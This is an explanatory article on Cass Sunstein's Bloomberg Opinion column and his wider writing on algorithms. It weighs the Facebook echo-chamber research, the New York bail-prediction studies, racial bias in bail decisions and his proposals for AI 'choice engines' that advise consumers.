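# Cass Sunstein's Bloomberg Opinion column on algorithms and AI regulation

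## The column, its author and the Facebook example

Cass R. Sunstein, an American law professor at Harvard, wrote an opinion column for Bloomberg, the financial news company, from 2012 until about the start of 2021. The column covered law, regulation and human judgment, and sometimes algorithms. An algorithm in this sense is a fixed procedure, today usually a statistical model, that turns data about a case into a prediction or a recommendation. One example is the software that orders posts on Facebook. In books, articles and other newspapers, Sunstein applied the same ideas to bail hearings, to AI tools that recommend purchases (he calls them choice engines) and to deepfakes, which are fabricated but realistic video or audio.

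### From the White House to Bloomberg

Sunstein made his name as a scholar of constitutional law and administrative law, which governs what public agencies may do. He taught at the University of Chicago for 27 years before moving to Harvard in 2008. That year he and the economist Richard Thaler published "Nudge", a book on how small changes in the way choices are presented can alter what people choose.

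Sunstein ran the White House Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) from September 2009 to August 2012, according to his *Curriculum Vitae*. The office reviews important draft regulations from federal agencies before the agencies can issue them, and it can send them back. Sunstein called it "the cockpit of the regulatory state", according to a Harvard Magazine profile. The Benton Institute's *Powerful Shaper of U.S. Rules Quits, With Critics in Wake* reports that he disappointed business interests and left environmental, health and consumer advocates even unhappier.

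He went from that job almost directly to the column. In late August 2012, Byers reported for Politico that Sunstein would write about law, economics and government for Bloomberg View, the company's year-old opinion site (*Sunstein joins Bloomberg View, BGov board*, 2012). Insurance Journal, a trade publication that reprinted some of the columns, has one on climate science from 28 August 2013 and one on workplace safety from 10 March 2020. Between those dates, the site became Bloomberg Opinion. *Bloomberg to combine Gadfly, View into one site* (Roush, 2018) reported Bloomberg's January 2018 announcement that it would merge View with its business commentary site under that name.

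The column's end date is harder to establish. The latest column with a firm date, on renewable energy, ran on 23 December 2020. Sunstein joined the Department of Homeland Security as a senior counselor in February 2021, and BloombergQuint's *Harvard’s Sunstein Joins Biden’s DHS to Shape Immigration Rules* lists his work for Bloomberg Opinion among his earlier activities.

### Five working ideas

In that December 2020 column, *What Biden’s good climate plan is missing so far*, Sunstein (2020) recommended a nudge, a change in how options are presented that steers people while leaving every option open. Under his proposal, "green by default," the utility enrolls customers in renewable energy automatically, and anyone who objects can opt out. People who never get round to choosing end up with green power.

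The outlook behind such a policy is libertarian paternalism, a term Sunstein and Thaler used in two 2003 articles for steering people toward what they themselves would judge better for them, while leaving them free to choose otherwise. *It's all Cass Sunstein's default*, a 2017 profile of Sunstein in strategy+business, opens with a tired commuter who queues for a donut, finds a tray of bananas at the front of the counter and takes a banana. Putting the bananas there helps the commuter if they already wanted to eat better, and the donuts are still for sale.

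A behavioral bias is a systematic error in judgment. One of Sunstein's examples comes from the psychologist Paul Rozin, who had people pour sugar into two bottles and then choose which to label "sugar" and which to label "sodium cyanide". Afterwards they were reluctant to take sugar from the bottle labeled cyanide, though they had put the label on themselves. A bias pushes judgments in one direction, whereas noise is unwanted variation. If two judges read the same file and one gives the defendant a year in prison while the other gives five, at least one of them is wrong, but nobody can tell which just from knowing whether judges are harsh or lenient on average. Sunstein wrote the book "Noise" (2021) with the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and Olivier Sibony.

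At OIRA, Sunstein worked daily with cost-benefit analysis, a method for judging whether a rule's benefits justify its costs, with both expressed in money as far as possible. Suppose a safety rule would cost industry $60 million a year and prevent ten deaths. An agency that values preventing one death at $10 million counts $100 million in benefits, so the rule passes. In a December 2013 column that Insurance Journal reprinted, Sunstein wrote that President Reagan began requiring federal agencies to do this analysis in 1981 and that presidents of both parties had kept the requirement.

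### "How Facebook Makes Us Dumber"

In his January 2016 column *How Facebook makes us dumber*, Sunstein (2016) asked why people accept falsehoods when the truth is so easy to find. He attributed this to confirmation bias, the tendency to seek information that confirms what one believes and ignore the rest. He drew this answer from a new study of Facebook users by Michela Del Vicario, of the Laboratory of Computational Social Science in Italy, and her coauthors.

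Del Vicario, Bessi and colleagues (2015) downloaded every post made on 67 public Facebook pages from 2010 to 2014, and users' reactions, for *Echo chambers in the age of misinformation*, the preprint of that study. Sunstein counts 32 pages that spread conspiracy theories and 35 that spread science news. Two more pages posted deliberate, sarcastic falsehoods, which the researchers used to test a model.

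For each post, the researchers built a tree of shares, with the first person to share it at the root and everyone who passed it on below. The size of the cascade is the number of sharers. They also scored each user as σ = 2ρ − 1, where ρ is the fraction of the user's likes that went to conspiracy posts. Scores run from −1 for someone who likes only science posts to 1 for someone who likes only conspiracy posts. When one user shares a post from another, the product of their scores is positive if they lean the same way and negative if they lean opposite ways. Two users who each gave 90% of their likes to conspiracy posts would both score 0.8, for a product of 0.64. If one of them had instead given 90% of their likes to science posts, the product would be −0.64.

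Negative products hardly ever turned up, and averaged over a whole cascade the product was never below zero. People passed posts along to people like themselves. In other respects the two kinds of content behaved differently:

| | Science news | Conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Largest cascade (sharers) | 952 | 2,422 |
| Spread complete in under two hours | 24.4% | 20.8% |
| Spread complete in under five hours | 39.5% | 40.8% |
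| Spread lasting more than a day | 26.8% | 17.8% |
| Average product at which cascades were larger | 0.5 to 0.8 | about 0.25 |

Sunstein's summary is right about the clusters but less precise about the rest. He wrote that conspiracy theories spread rapidly within like-minded communities. Many did, but so did science news, and Del Vicario and colleagues concluded that conspiracy stories take hold more slowly and that the bigger ones last longer. The last row of the table also shows that the larger conspiracy cascades ran through people who were only mildly alike on average, which is not what one would expect if falsehoods traveled farthest in the most isolated groups.

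The researchers then simulated the process with a model in which each user has an opinion and each news item a position, both between 0 and 1. A user shares an item when the two are close enough, and items travel only along links between like-minded users. With the best settings, the average simulated cascade had 23.4 sharers, against 23.5 for the real posts from the troll pages, although the real sizes varied far more. Because the researchers built a preference for agreeable news into the model, the close averages are not evidence that real users have one.

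### What users choose and what Facebook shows them

Users and Facebook's ranking algorithm both affect which posts get shared. Users choose their friends and pages, and decide what to like and share. The algorithm orders the available posts, and few people scroll to the bottom.

A man who follows conspiracy pages might never share a story about vaccine safety because he scrolls past the ones he sees, which would fit confirmation bias. But his friends may not post such stories, or the algorithm may rank them so low that he never reaches them. The data would look the same in each case, because Del Vicario and colleagues recorded likes and shares but not what appeared on users' screens. Their study could show what users did with the posts that reached them, but without showing what ranking contributed, it could not establish that the users' own bias explained the clusters.

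Eytan Bakshy, Solomon Messing and Lada Adamic, researchers at Facebook, did have such records. They reported in *Science* in 2015 that, among users who stated their politics on their profiles, both ranking and users' own clicking reduced exposure to opposing news, and that clicking reduced it more overall. Their study supports Sunstein's reading better than the one he cited.

Del Vicario's group later came to use Sunstein's term, confirmation bias. The preprint is about "homogeneity", the similarity of people who share with each other. In the version published in January 2016, the researchers added that gathering in like-minded communities fosters confirmation bias, which makes the bias at least partly a product of the echo chamber. *Debunking in a world of tribes*, a later paper from the group, describes the causation as Sunstein did, with confirmation bias helping echo chambers to form.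 Probably both happen. Sunstein also wrote that there was "little doubt" of something similar on Twitter, which went beyond the data. *Online Influence Campaigns* (2025) gives a reason for caution, which is that Facebook's comparatively closed structure may itself make its communities more uniform.

### Group polarization

In the column, Sunstein adds group polarization, a step that Del Vicario and her coauthors had left out. Group polarization means that like-minded people who talk to each other tend to end up with a more extreme version of their original view. Sunstein had been writing about it since at least 2000, and his paper "The Law of Group Polarization" appeared in a philosophy journal in 2002.

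There are several explanations for the effect, and Sunstein chose the one that best fits Facebook. Someone who decides alone that a higher minimum wage is a very good idea may hold that view tentatively. When they learn that many others agree, they become more confident, which leads them to a more extreme position and perhaps to disdain for anyone who disagrees. Each time this happens, they also become more receptive to news that supports their view.

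Good experimental evidence supports this for face-to-face groups, and some of it comes from Sunstein's own work. In 2005 he, David Schkade and Reid Hastie brought together small groups of residents in liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs to discuss climate change, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions. After the discussions, the Boulder groups had moved left, the Colorado Springs groups had moved right, and opinions within the groups had become more uniform.

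Sunstein wrote that the same thing "almost certainly" happened on Facebook, but Del Vicario and colleagues did not measure users' opinions or how they changed. Sunstein relied on the same team's related work on debunking, which a later overview, *Misinformation spreading on Facebook* (2017), summarizes. Few users of conspiracy pages engaged with posts that corrected conspiracy theories, and those who did became more active on conspiracy pages afterwards. He took this as a sign of stronger commitment to the false belief. He may be right, but the researchers measured activity rather than belief, and people who argue with a correction are likely to have been the most enthusiastic members of the group already.

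His remedies in the column were mild and relied on readers' judgment. He wanted a culture of humility and openness, and he thought companies such as Google could help people judge whether a source deserves trust. Six months later, in July, he objected to a company's decision about how to rank posts, a problem that users could not solve by being humble. Facebook had announced that it would favor posts from friends and family. In *Facebook's New News Feed Isn't Progress*, Sunstein (2016) contrasted this with John Stuart Mill's praise of contact with people unlike oneself.

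### "#Republic" and the experiments

The book "#Republic: Divided Democracy in the Age of Social Media" (2017) brings the two complaints together. It is the third version of an argument that Sunstein first made in "Republic.com" in 2001. Facebook did not exist then, and he was worried about people filtering the news for themselves, not about its algorithm. At his Carnegie Council talk in May 2017, *#Republic* (2017), the host said that people who customize their information lose serendipity, because they are less likely to come across things they did not go looking for. In the book Sunstein asks for an "architecture of serendipity", meaning feeds and sites that show people topics and opinions they did not choose, and he suggests that Facebook try a button for opposing viewpoints.

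Christopher Bail and colleagues tested a similar idea on Twitter and reported the results in 2018. They paid Democrats and Republicans to follow, for a month, an account that reposted messages from the other side. The Republicans became more conservative, and the Democrats became slightly more liberal, though the Democrats' change was too small to distinguish from chance. Exposure alone, at least in that form, did not reduce polarization and may have increased it.

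Larger experiments followed during the 2020 American election, when Meta, Facebook's parent company, let academics alter the feeds of consenting users. Andrew Guess and colleagues replaced the ranking algorithm with a chronological feed for three months. People spent much less time on the platform and saw a different mix of posts, but their political attitudes did not measurably change. Brendan Nyhan and colleagues cut posts from like-minded sources by about a third in the feeds of 23,377 users and also found no measurable effect on polarization. These results count against the idea that a feed quickly makes people more extreme, or that a better feed quickly undoes it, but they are little evidence of what ten years of one kind of feed might do.

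The content of the posts may matter more than whether they come from the user's own side. In late 2025 Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues reported an experiment on X, formerly Twitter, in which a browser extension moved posts hostile to the other party up or down users' feeds for ten days. Users' feelings toward that party warmed by about two points on a hundred-point scale when the posts were moved down, and cooled by about the same amount when they were moved up. The change was small but fast, and it came from ranking alone.

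### Terrific, on balance

In January 2018 Sunstein wrote a guest essay for Facebook's website titled "Is Social Media Good or Bad for Democracy?" His opening answer was that on balance the platforms are "not merely good; they are terrific", as quoted in a blog post on *Facebook Says Social Media Is Not Always Healthy for Democracy* (2018). He reasoned that self-government requires people to get and share information, and that social media make both much easier.

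Readers of "#Republic" might have been surprised, but the two positions are compatible. A former head of OIRA would see nothing odd in saying that a product's benefits exceed its harms and that the harms are still worth reducing. But Sunstein's verdict includes no estimate of the benefits or the harms, which he would have demanded from an agency. The verdict, which was favorable to Facebook, also appeared on the company's own website.

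In 2016 Sunstein had asked users to be humbler, but he had less confidence in readers by the time he wrote a later Bloomberg Opinion column, which mentions lies about the 2020 election. *The free speech debate about social media is broken* argues that people tend to believe what they hear, and that a false claim leaves a trace even after they learn it is false, so corrections and warning labels are not enough. Sunstein wanted Facebook to change its News Feed ranking so that fewer people would see the most harmful lies, and to remove those lies only where they seriously threatened health, safety or democracy.

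## Algorithms compared with judges and doctors

In his columns about Facebook, Sunstein treated a ranking algorithm as part of the problem. In his academic work, he is more favorable to algorithms and argues that a well-designed one will often predict better than a trained professional because it reduces both bias and noise. He does not appear to have made this argument in his Bloomberg column. His 2019 article in *Social Research*, "Algorithms, Correcting Biases", dealt with bias. The book *Noise* followed in 2021, and his 2023 article "The Use of Algorithms in Society" covered both bias and noise.

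The claim that algorithms are less noisy than people is nearly true by definition, because a formula gives the same answer to the same case every time. In "Noise", Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein describe an insurance company whose executives expected two underwriters to quote prices about 10% apart for the same case. The typical difference was 55%. A formula's answer may be wrong every time, though, so only evidence can show whether an algorithm is also less biased than the people it would replace.

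### The New York bail study

Sunstein's main evidence is a 2017 study by Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* compared New York City judges' bail decisions with the predictions of a machine-learning model. The researchers thanked Sunstein for comments, and he later wrote about discrimination with three of them.

Soon after an arrest, and before guilt or punishment is decided, a judge decides whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. New York law told judges to consider only the risk that the defendant would fail to appear in court, so their task was formally just to predict that risk.

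The researchers began with 1,460,462 cases from arrests between November 2008 and November 2013. A judge had to decide on release in 758,027 of them. They set aside 203,338 of these for a final check, then used four-fifths of the other 554,689 to train the model and one-fifth to test it. Judges had released 73.6% of the defendants, and 15.2% of those released missed a court date.

The model consists of many decision trees. Each tree sorts defendants into groups by a series of questions, such as whether they have missed court before, and assigns a risk to each group. One small tree predicts poorly, so the method keeps adding trees, fitting each new one to the remaining errors. The inputs included the current charge, the criminal record, earlier missed court dates and age, but not race.

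The model's predictions were good but not remarkable. Given a random pair of released defendants, one who missed court and one who did not, it assigned the higher risk to the one who missed court about 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But it could still catch errors the judges made. They released 48.5% of the defendants it placed in the riskiest 1%, and 56.3% of those released failed to appear.

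### What the jailed defendants would have done

Defendants in jail cannot skip court, so nobody knows whether they would have. Suppose two young men have identical records, but one tells the judge he plans to leave the state. The judge jails him and releases the other, who turns up for trial. A model trained only on released defendants will rate both men as safe, and a careless comparison will count the judge's good decision as a mistake.

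Kleinberg and colleagues had two ways around this. The first relies on the duty roster, which largely determines which judge hears a case, so strict and lenient judges see similar defendants. The most lenient fifth of judges released 82.9% of their defendants. The researchers took those released defendants, whose behavior they knew, and simulated jailing more of them, starting with those at highest predicted risk, until the jailing rate matched that of a stricter group. The next most lenient fifth of judges jailed an extra 6.6% of all defendants and had 9.9% fewer missed court dates. Jailing the same number of extra defendants in order of predicted risk would have reduced missed court dates by 20.1%.

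This method can only simulate jailing more people. To simulate a rule that also releases people, the researchers had to guess how often jailed defendants would have missed court dates if released, and they assumed the same rate as for similar defendants whom judges had released. On that assumption, the rule could cut missed court dates by 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut the number of people in jail by about 42% without increasing missed court dates.

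When the researchers made the harshest assumption, that everyone jailed by the most lenient judges would have missed court, the two gains shrank to 14.4% and 18.5%. Under the original assumption, the gains in a national dataset of 151,461 felony defendants were 18.8% and 24.5%. So there is probably still a gain after accounting for information that judges have and the model lacks, but its size is much less certain than the usual headline of 25% or 40% suggests.

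In the New York results, Kleinberg and colleagues use "crime" as shorthand for failure to appear in court. Sunstein keeps the word in *Algorithms, Correcting Biases*, his Oxford Law Blogs summary of his article, and says the algorithm could prevent "thousands of crimes". The algorithm would reduce re-arrests by 11.1%, less than half as much as missed court dates. A model trained to predict murder, rape and robbery would cut re-arrests for those crimes by 57%, but missed court dates by only 3.4%. Choosing what the algorithm should predict is a political decision.

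### Race

The model did not use race, but its inputs could still stand in for it. The researchers therefore compared several rules that all jail as many people as the judges did:

| Rule | Change in missed court dates | Black share of those jailed | Hispanic share of those jailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges' actual decisions | – | 57.3% | 31.6% |
| Highest predicted risk first | −24.7% | 59.8% | 30.2% |
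| Same, but matching the judges' racial shares | −24.6% | 57.3% | 31.6% |
| Same, but with equal release rates for all races | −23.0% | 48.8% | 33.2% |

Equalizing release rates across racial groups would reduce the improvement by less than two percentage points. Sunstein rightly emphasizes this on Oxford Law Blogs, because a judge cannot tell the public how many missed court dates would result from a given racial balance. He adds that a rule that matched the crime rate under the judges' decisions would jail roughly 40% fewer Black defendants and 45% fewer Hispanic defendants, since it would jail far fewer people overall.

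### Where judges go wrong

Sunstein coined the term "current offense bias" for the judges' error of giving too much weight to the current charge. For example, a judge might release a man with a long history of missed court dates because this time he only shoplifted, but keep a first offender with a steady record in jail because the charge sounds serious. Sunstein calls this a cousin of availability bias, the tendency to judge how likely something is by how easily it comes to mind.

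The bias is plausible, but Sunstein relies heavily on it. In a 2023 lecture on the American Philosophical Association's blog, *Overcoming Cognitive Bias with Algorithms*, he says that Kleinberg and colleagues gave the point two brief sentences. They tested noise much more thoroughly. They trained a second model to predict judges' decisions, without showing it how any defendant behaved. Its predictions reflect the judges' habits, including their biases, but not their moods or the defendant's clothes or manner. If what judges notice in the courtroom helped them, this model should have done worse than they did. It did better, closing about half the gap between the judges' results and those of the model that predicts risk. Roughly half of the possible gain therefore came from removing inconsistency, and the other half from weighing the facts in the file better. That supports both parts of Sunstein's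 claim, though it does not establish that the current charge is the main thing judges misjudge.

The lecture also covers "mugshot bias", from later work by Jens Ludwig and Sendhil Mullainathan, two of the bail study's authors. They found that a defendant's photograph helps predict whether the judge will jail them, after controlling for race, skin color and demographics. Judges were more likely to release people who looked well-groomed or had fuller faces. Nobody had suspected the second pattern before an algorithm found it.

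Rambachan and Ludwig (2024), in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, used the same cases to estimate how many judges make such mistakes, but allowed for more possible explanations of the judges' decisions. For each of the 25 busiest judges, they tested whether any private information, combined with preferences about traits such as the defendant's race and age, could make the judge's decisions consistent with accurate predictions. The decisions of at least 20% of these judges could not be explained this way. Those judges distinguished too little between low-risk and high-risk defendants.

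Kleinberg and colleagues had found that their algorithm outperformed all 25 of the busiest judges. The newer figure is a much more cautious basis for saying that judges err. It is a minimum, because a judge who passes the test may still predict badly. Both studies cover decisions made before New York changed its bail rules in 2019.

### Doctors and heart attacks

Sunstein's second case comes from emergency medicine. In "Diagnosing Physician Error," published in 2022, Mullainathan and the physician Ziad Obermeyer trained an algorithm to predict which emergency patients would test positive for a blocked coronary artery, then compared its predictions with doctors' decisions about whom to test.

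Doctors tested many patients whose risk was predictably low, and these patients gained little from the tests. They also sent home patients whose risk was predictably high, some of whom later had heart attacks or died. If a hospital simply paid for fewer tests, doctors would test fewer low-risk patients but also send home more high-risk ones.

The missing outcomes here are those of untested patients. The researchers followed these patients' later health and compared shifts on which doctors happened to test more with shifts on which they tested less. Doctors erred partly because they relied too heavily on striking symptoms such as chest pain. In "The Use of Algorithms in Society", Sunstein calls this "current symptom bias" and presents it as the medical version of current offense bias. The parallel is a good one, and it makes his general claim less dependent on evidence from bail decisions,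 although Mullainathan worked on both studies and they share a method.

### Discrimination by judges and by algorithms

Sunstein wrote on Oxford Law Blogs that the bail algorithm is not a discriminator, "at least not when compared with human judges". That is a low bar, because economists have found that judges discriminate. *Racial Bias in Bail Decisions* looks at defendants in Miami and Philadelphia whom judges only just decided to release. If judges held everyone to the same standard, these borderline defendants would be equally risky whatever their race. The white defendants were 19.8 percentage points more likely to be rearrested than the Black defendants, so judges had required Black defendants to pose a much lower risk before releasing them. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2022) attributes two-thirds of the gap in release rates between white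 and Black defendants in New York to unequal treatment of people who posed the same risk.

The same three economists also applied their test to a machine-learning algorithm in New York. Its recommendations favored white defendants too, even though race was not one of its inputs. Unequal treatment of equally risky people accounted for 77% of the racial gap in its recommendations.

Sunstein (2022), in *Governing by Algorithm*, accepts that an algorithm can perpetuate discrimination through its inputs or through what it is designed to predict. Obermeyer and colleagues documented the second problem in 2019 in a widely used health algorithm, which predicted patients' costs as a stand-in for their illness. Because the health system spent less on Black patients, the algorithm rated them as healthier than they were.

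His stronger reply is that algorithms make discrimination easier to detect. He developed it with Kleinberg, Ludwig and Mullainathan in "Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms" (2018). An investigator can rerun an algorithm with only the defendant's race changed, and can check what its designers told it to predict and which data they used. Nobody can rerun a judge's decision this way, and judges may not know their own reasons. But the paper argues that algorithms offer this advantage only if the law makes designers keep records of what they told the algorithm to predict and which data they used, and open those records to inspection.

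Cathy O'Neil, a mathematician who wrote "Weapons of Math Destruction", had complained in March 2018 that cities were not meeting that condition. Her column on Philadelphia's plan for a bail algorithm, *Big Data Alone Can't Fix a Broken Bail System*, ran in Bloomberg View, Sunstein's outlet, but it doesn't mention him or the New York study. Philadelphia had kept the algorithm's variables secret. O'Neil feared that it would use zip codes and prior arrests, which would count against people from heavily policed Black neighborhoods.

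She also reported that such tools often changed little. In Kentucky, risk scores had a small and temporary effect on judges' decisions and did not change the racial gap in detention. Washington, D.C., had reduced pretrial detention mostly by changing its standards. These findings are a serious problem for basing policy on the New York results, because Kleinberg and colleagues assumed that judges would always follow the algorithm. They acknowledged that only pilot projects could show the real effect.

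In "AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans" (2024), Daniel Solove and Hideyuki Matsumi object to the comparison itself. They argue that Sunstein and others picture a machine as a person without the bias and noise, when it actually decides in a different way, using what people can quantify and leaving out moral and emotional considerations. This is less of a problem for bail than for most decisions about people, because the law had already narrowed the question to a prediction. It would matter a great deal in sentencing, where remorse and what the offender deserves count, and Kleinberg and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions about sentencing from predictions of reoffending. Sunstein is less careful when he writes that the algorithm does better "along every dimension that matters", although the New York data did not record whether a defendant had a job or a family.

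### When judges overrule the algorithm

In practice a judge usually sees the algorithm's recommendation and may overrule it. Sunstein accepts that the best 10% of judges beat the algorithm. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2022) has a matching figure, but only for cases in which bail judges departed from a recommendation. In those cases, 10% of the judges did better than the algorithm and 90% did worse, and most chose no better than chance.

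The result shows that a few judges can improve on the algorithm's advice. It does not show that one judge in ten would outperform the algorithm unaided, because these judges had its advice in front of them. According to Angelova and colleagues, the better judges made more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked and overreacted less to striking events. A court might let these judges overrule the algorithm and discourage the rest from doing so, but it would first need a long record of each judge's decisions to identify them.

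### What nobody can predict

Sunstein's 2025 book "Imperfect Oracle" covers both the promise and the limits of AI prediction. He had described those limits in the 2023 lecture. An algorithm may lack the data to predict how people will influence each other, or how timing and mood will affect them. It may lack local knowledge, and it cannot easily detect preferences that people hide. It may also fail to predict shocks such as a pandemic.

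His best example is an experiment by Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts. About 14,000 visitors to a website could listen to 48 unknown songs and download them. Half chose without knowing what others had downloaded. The researchers divided the rest into eight groups and showed people how often their own group had downloaded each song. The same song could be a hit in one group and a flop in another, depending on what the first few listeners happened to like. The best songs rarely did very badly and the worst rarely did very well, but almost anything could happen to those in between. More data about the songs would not have helped predict the hits, because they depended on choices the first listeners had not yet made.

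Revolutions are also hard to predict, as the economist Timur Kuran argued before modern algorithms arrived. People under a repressive government hide what they think, and each will join a protest only once enough others have. An algorithm might learn something about these hidden opinions from internet searches, but it would still have to predict who will see whom in the street, and when.

AI forecasting has improved quickly since that lecture. "FutureEval Summer 2026 Results" (Ben Wilson, December 2026) compares ten professional forecasters with the ten best AI bots on Metaculus, a forecasting platform. On questions from May to August 2026, the professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. Their lead was 20 points in spring 2025.

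The result has little bearing on Sunstein's argument. It counts against the expectation that people would keep an advantage on hard questions about the world, but he claimed such an advantage only for some cases, chiefly those that depend on local knowledge. Professional forecasters, like the bots, work largely from public information. His main point is that people and machines will both do badly on some questions, and two forecasters can tie when both do badly. A better test would be whether bots could predict which songs will become hits before anyone has heard them.

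## Choice engines: AI that helps people choose

In a series of papers since 2024, Sunstein has written about AI that advises people on their own decisions, such as which car to buy or which retirement plan to join. He calls such a tool a choice engine. Unlike a bail algorithm, which advises a judge about someone else, it recommends one or more options to users based on what they tell it about themselves and what they want. *Brave New World?* (Sunstein, 2024) gives the example of a laptop that must cost under $1,200, weigh less than three pounds and run for eight hours on a charge. A simple algorithm or a chatbot could match those requirements to a list of laptops. When Sunstein told ChatGPT that he lived in a suburban house and liked large dogs, it suggested eight breeds, and he thought the answer was excellent.

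### From "Nudge" to "Liberal AI"

The idea is older than chatbots. In "Nudge", Thaler and Sunstein proposed a scheme called RECAP ("Record, Evaluate, and Compare Alternative Prices"). According to a 2013 article by Thaler and Will Tucker, the Obama administration adopted a version called Smart Disclosure, which meant releasing complicated product information in a format that computers can read. Sunstein, then head of OIRA, issued the guidance to agencies in 2011.

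Thaler's slides *Smart Disclosure*, which a web archive saved in October 2012, already used the term "choice engines" for the websites that would read these files. A borrower who would never read 50 pages of mortgage documents could upload one file, and the site would flag dangerous terms and look for better loans. Thaler had evidence that ordinary disclosure fails even with experts. Before a White House conference on the subject, the organizers sent 300 civil servants a form with fine print. About 80% ordered the "healthy lunch option" without reading that it might be a bean sprout and soy cheese sandwich.

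In *Choosing Not to Choose*, Sunstein (2014) went beyond comparing options and considered letting a company pick one. With enough data about past purchases, a seller could give each customer a different default. Doerfler, in *Affording Choice*, a review of Sunstein's book also titled *Choosing Not to Choose*, imagines Amazon selecting your toilet paper and OkCupid your dates unless you object. Most people Sunstein surveyed preferred to do their own shopping.

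No Bloomberg column by Sunstein appears to use the term "choice engine". He developed the idea in articles and books, and added AI to it only after the column had ended. "Choice engines and paternalistic AI" (2024) is about saving consumers money, time and health problems. The longer "Brave New World?", published in a law journal in 2025, also covers harm to other people. Sunstein repeated its argument that year in the chapter "Artificial Intelligence" of his book *Manipulation*. In "Liberal AI" (February 2026), he goes further, arguing that choice engines can serve personal autonomy and dignity, and make life "more free".

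### Costs to one's future self

An internality is a cost that a person's choice imposes on their own future self. Sunstein attributes internalities to missing information and behavioral bias. The bias he discusses most is present bias, which leads people to give too little weight to the future. The Regulatory Review's *Harnessing AI to Combat Climate Change*, a report on one of his talks, gives his example of a person who chooses $10 today over $20 in a month.

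Governments usually respond with labels, taxes or rules that treat everyone alike, and these can fail to help the people they are meant for. Sunstein cites evidence that calorie labels affect people with good self-control more than people who lack it. Graphic warnings on sugary drinks have the same problem, and the average person in one large sample would have paid about $1 not to see them. A choice engine could in principle give each person only the help they need.

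In a hypothetical example, a car costs $25,000 as a gasoline model and $27,500 as a hybrid. A commuter who plans to keep the car for eight years would save $500 a year on fuel with the hybrid. If she ignores the future savings, she compares only the prices and buys the gasoline model.

Future savings are worth less than money today because money can earn interest. At a discount rate of 4%, saving S dollars a year for eight years is worth S × (1 − 1.04⁻⁸) / 0.04 today, or about 6.73 × S. The commuter's fuel savings are worth about $3,370, which is $870 more than the extra price of the hybrid. That $870 is the internality, and an engine that calculated it would recommend the hybrid. A retiree who drives about a third less would save $320 a year, worth about $2,150, so the engine should recommend the gasoline car to him.

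The commuter could make this mistake even if she gave some weight to future fuel costs. Kenneth Gillingham and colleagues studied car buyers after a correction to misstated mileage figures, and found that buyers treated a dollar of future fuel costs like 16 to 39 cents on the purchase price. Even at 39 cents, the commuter would value her savings at about $1,310 and turn the hybrid down.

Other studies disagree, finding that buyers switch to different cars when gasoline prices change, which suggests that they do pay attention to fuel costs. Sunstein concedes that the question is open. The answer affects how much fuel economy standards are worth. The Obama administration estimated the benefits of its standards at $633 billion, 84% of which was money that drivers would save on fuel. If buyers already take fuel costs into account, much of that benefit disappears, because they had other reasons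 for choosing the cars they did. A choice engine is less risky than a standard in this respect, since buyers who have already considered fuel costs can easily ignore its advice.

Sunstein also asked ChatGPT for a mid-size car with good fuel economy. It listed seven with their mileage, and he called the answer "pretty good". The answer left out prices and fuel costs, so it would not have helped the commuter. A current chatbot could easily do the calculation if she asked, but a buyer who ignores future costs is unlikely to ask. An engine therefore has to bring up those costs itself to correct an internality.

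### Adding pollution

An externality is a cost that a person's choice imposes on others. Sunstein (2024), in *AI, Reducing Internalities and Externalities*, suggests that engines could count these costs as well. For carbon dioxide, he would use an estimate of the damage that each ton does, which he sets at $100 for simplicity. Suppose that the hybrid would cut the commuter's emissions by 1.25 tons a year and the retiree's by 0.8 tons. Over eight years, in today's money, the invented figures come out like this:

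| | Commuter | Retiree |
|---|---|---|
| Extra price of the hybrid | $2,500 | $2,500 |
| Value of fuel savings | $3,370 | $2,150 |
| Better car for the buyer | Hybrid, by $870 | Gasoline, by $350 |
| Value of avoided carbon damage | $840 | $540 |
| Better car with pollution counted | Hybrid, by $1,710 | Hybrid, by $190 |

The commuter's advice stays the same, but the retiree's changes. He would now pay $350 for a benefit that goes to other people. Asking this of him may be good, but it is not paternalism, because the engine is no longer correcting a mistake about his own interests. An engine that labeled the hybrid "best" without explanation would mislead him. Sunstein wants the engine to be open about this. It could count pollution only when users ask for that, or show them the ranking both with and without it.

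He also accepts the standard economic view that a tax is the best response to pollution. With a carbon tax of $100 a ton, the hybrid would become the cheaper car for the retiree too, and the engine could again recommend what is best for its user. Without the tax, an engine has to rely on goodwill. It also has to weigh pollution against price. When Sunstein asked ChatGPT to account for the social cost of carbon, it put a Tesla first based on the lowest emissions, without comparing the cars' prices with the damage they would avoid.

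### How hard an engine should push

Sunstein describes choice engines that apply different degrees of pressure, mostly using retirement plans as his example. An engine that only presents a menu of suitable plans need not be paternalistic. One that labels a plan "Best For You", or enrolls workers in it unless they opt out, steers them but leaves the decision to them. A moderately paternalistic engine makes bad choices harder, such as by requiring extra clicks or asking workers if they are sure they want a plan with high fees. A highly paternalistic one forbids every plan but the one it picked, or makes the others very hard to get.

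Sunstein usually stops before that last degree, because people differ. A ban on the gasoline car would help the commuter but cost the retiree $350. In *Paternalism after behavioral economics*, Sunstein (2026) argues that coercion is easier to defend when all or most people make the same mistake. Nudges often do better when people vary, and it makes sense to leave people alone when they are well informed and unbiased.

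His restraint therefore depends on the facts. In "Brave New World?" he calls freedom of choice "only a presumption", and he thinks fuel economy standards might do more good than a carbon tax if buyers neglect large savings. He holds this view even though he cites an estimate that a standard is at least six times less cost-effective than a fuel tax at reducing gasoline use.

Personalization also weakens Sunstein's main argument against coercion. If the trouble with a ban is that one rule cannot suit both the commuter and the retiree, an engine with enough information about both could order each to do something different. Sunstein could still object that the engine may be wrong or deceptive, and that the freedom to refuse protects users when it is. The appeal to dignity in "Liberal AI" could be another objection, and it would hold even if the engine were always right.

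### Biased engines and paid engines

Sunstein names several ways choice engines could go wrong. A crude one might judge people by age and income alone, repeating the faults of a label that treats everyone alike. An engine might also share human biases, or have new ones that nobody has named yet. His evidence for this was a 2023 paper on ChatGPT, which is now very old for AI research.

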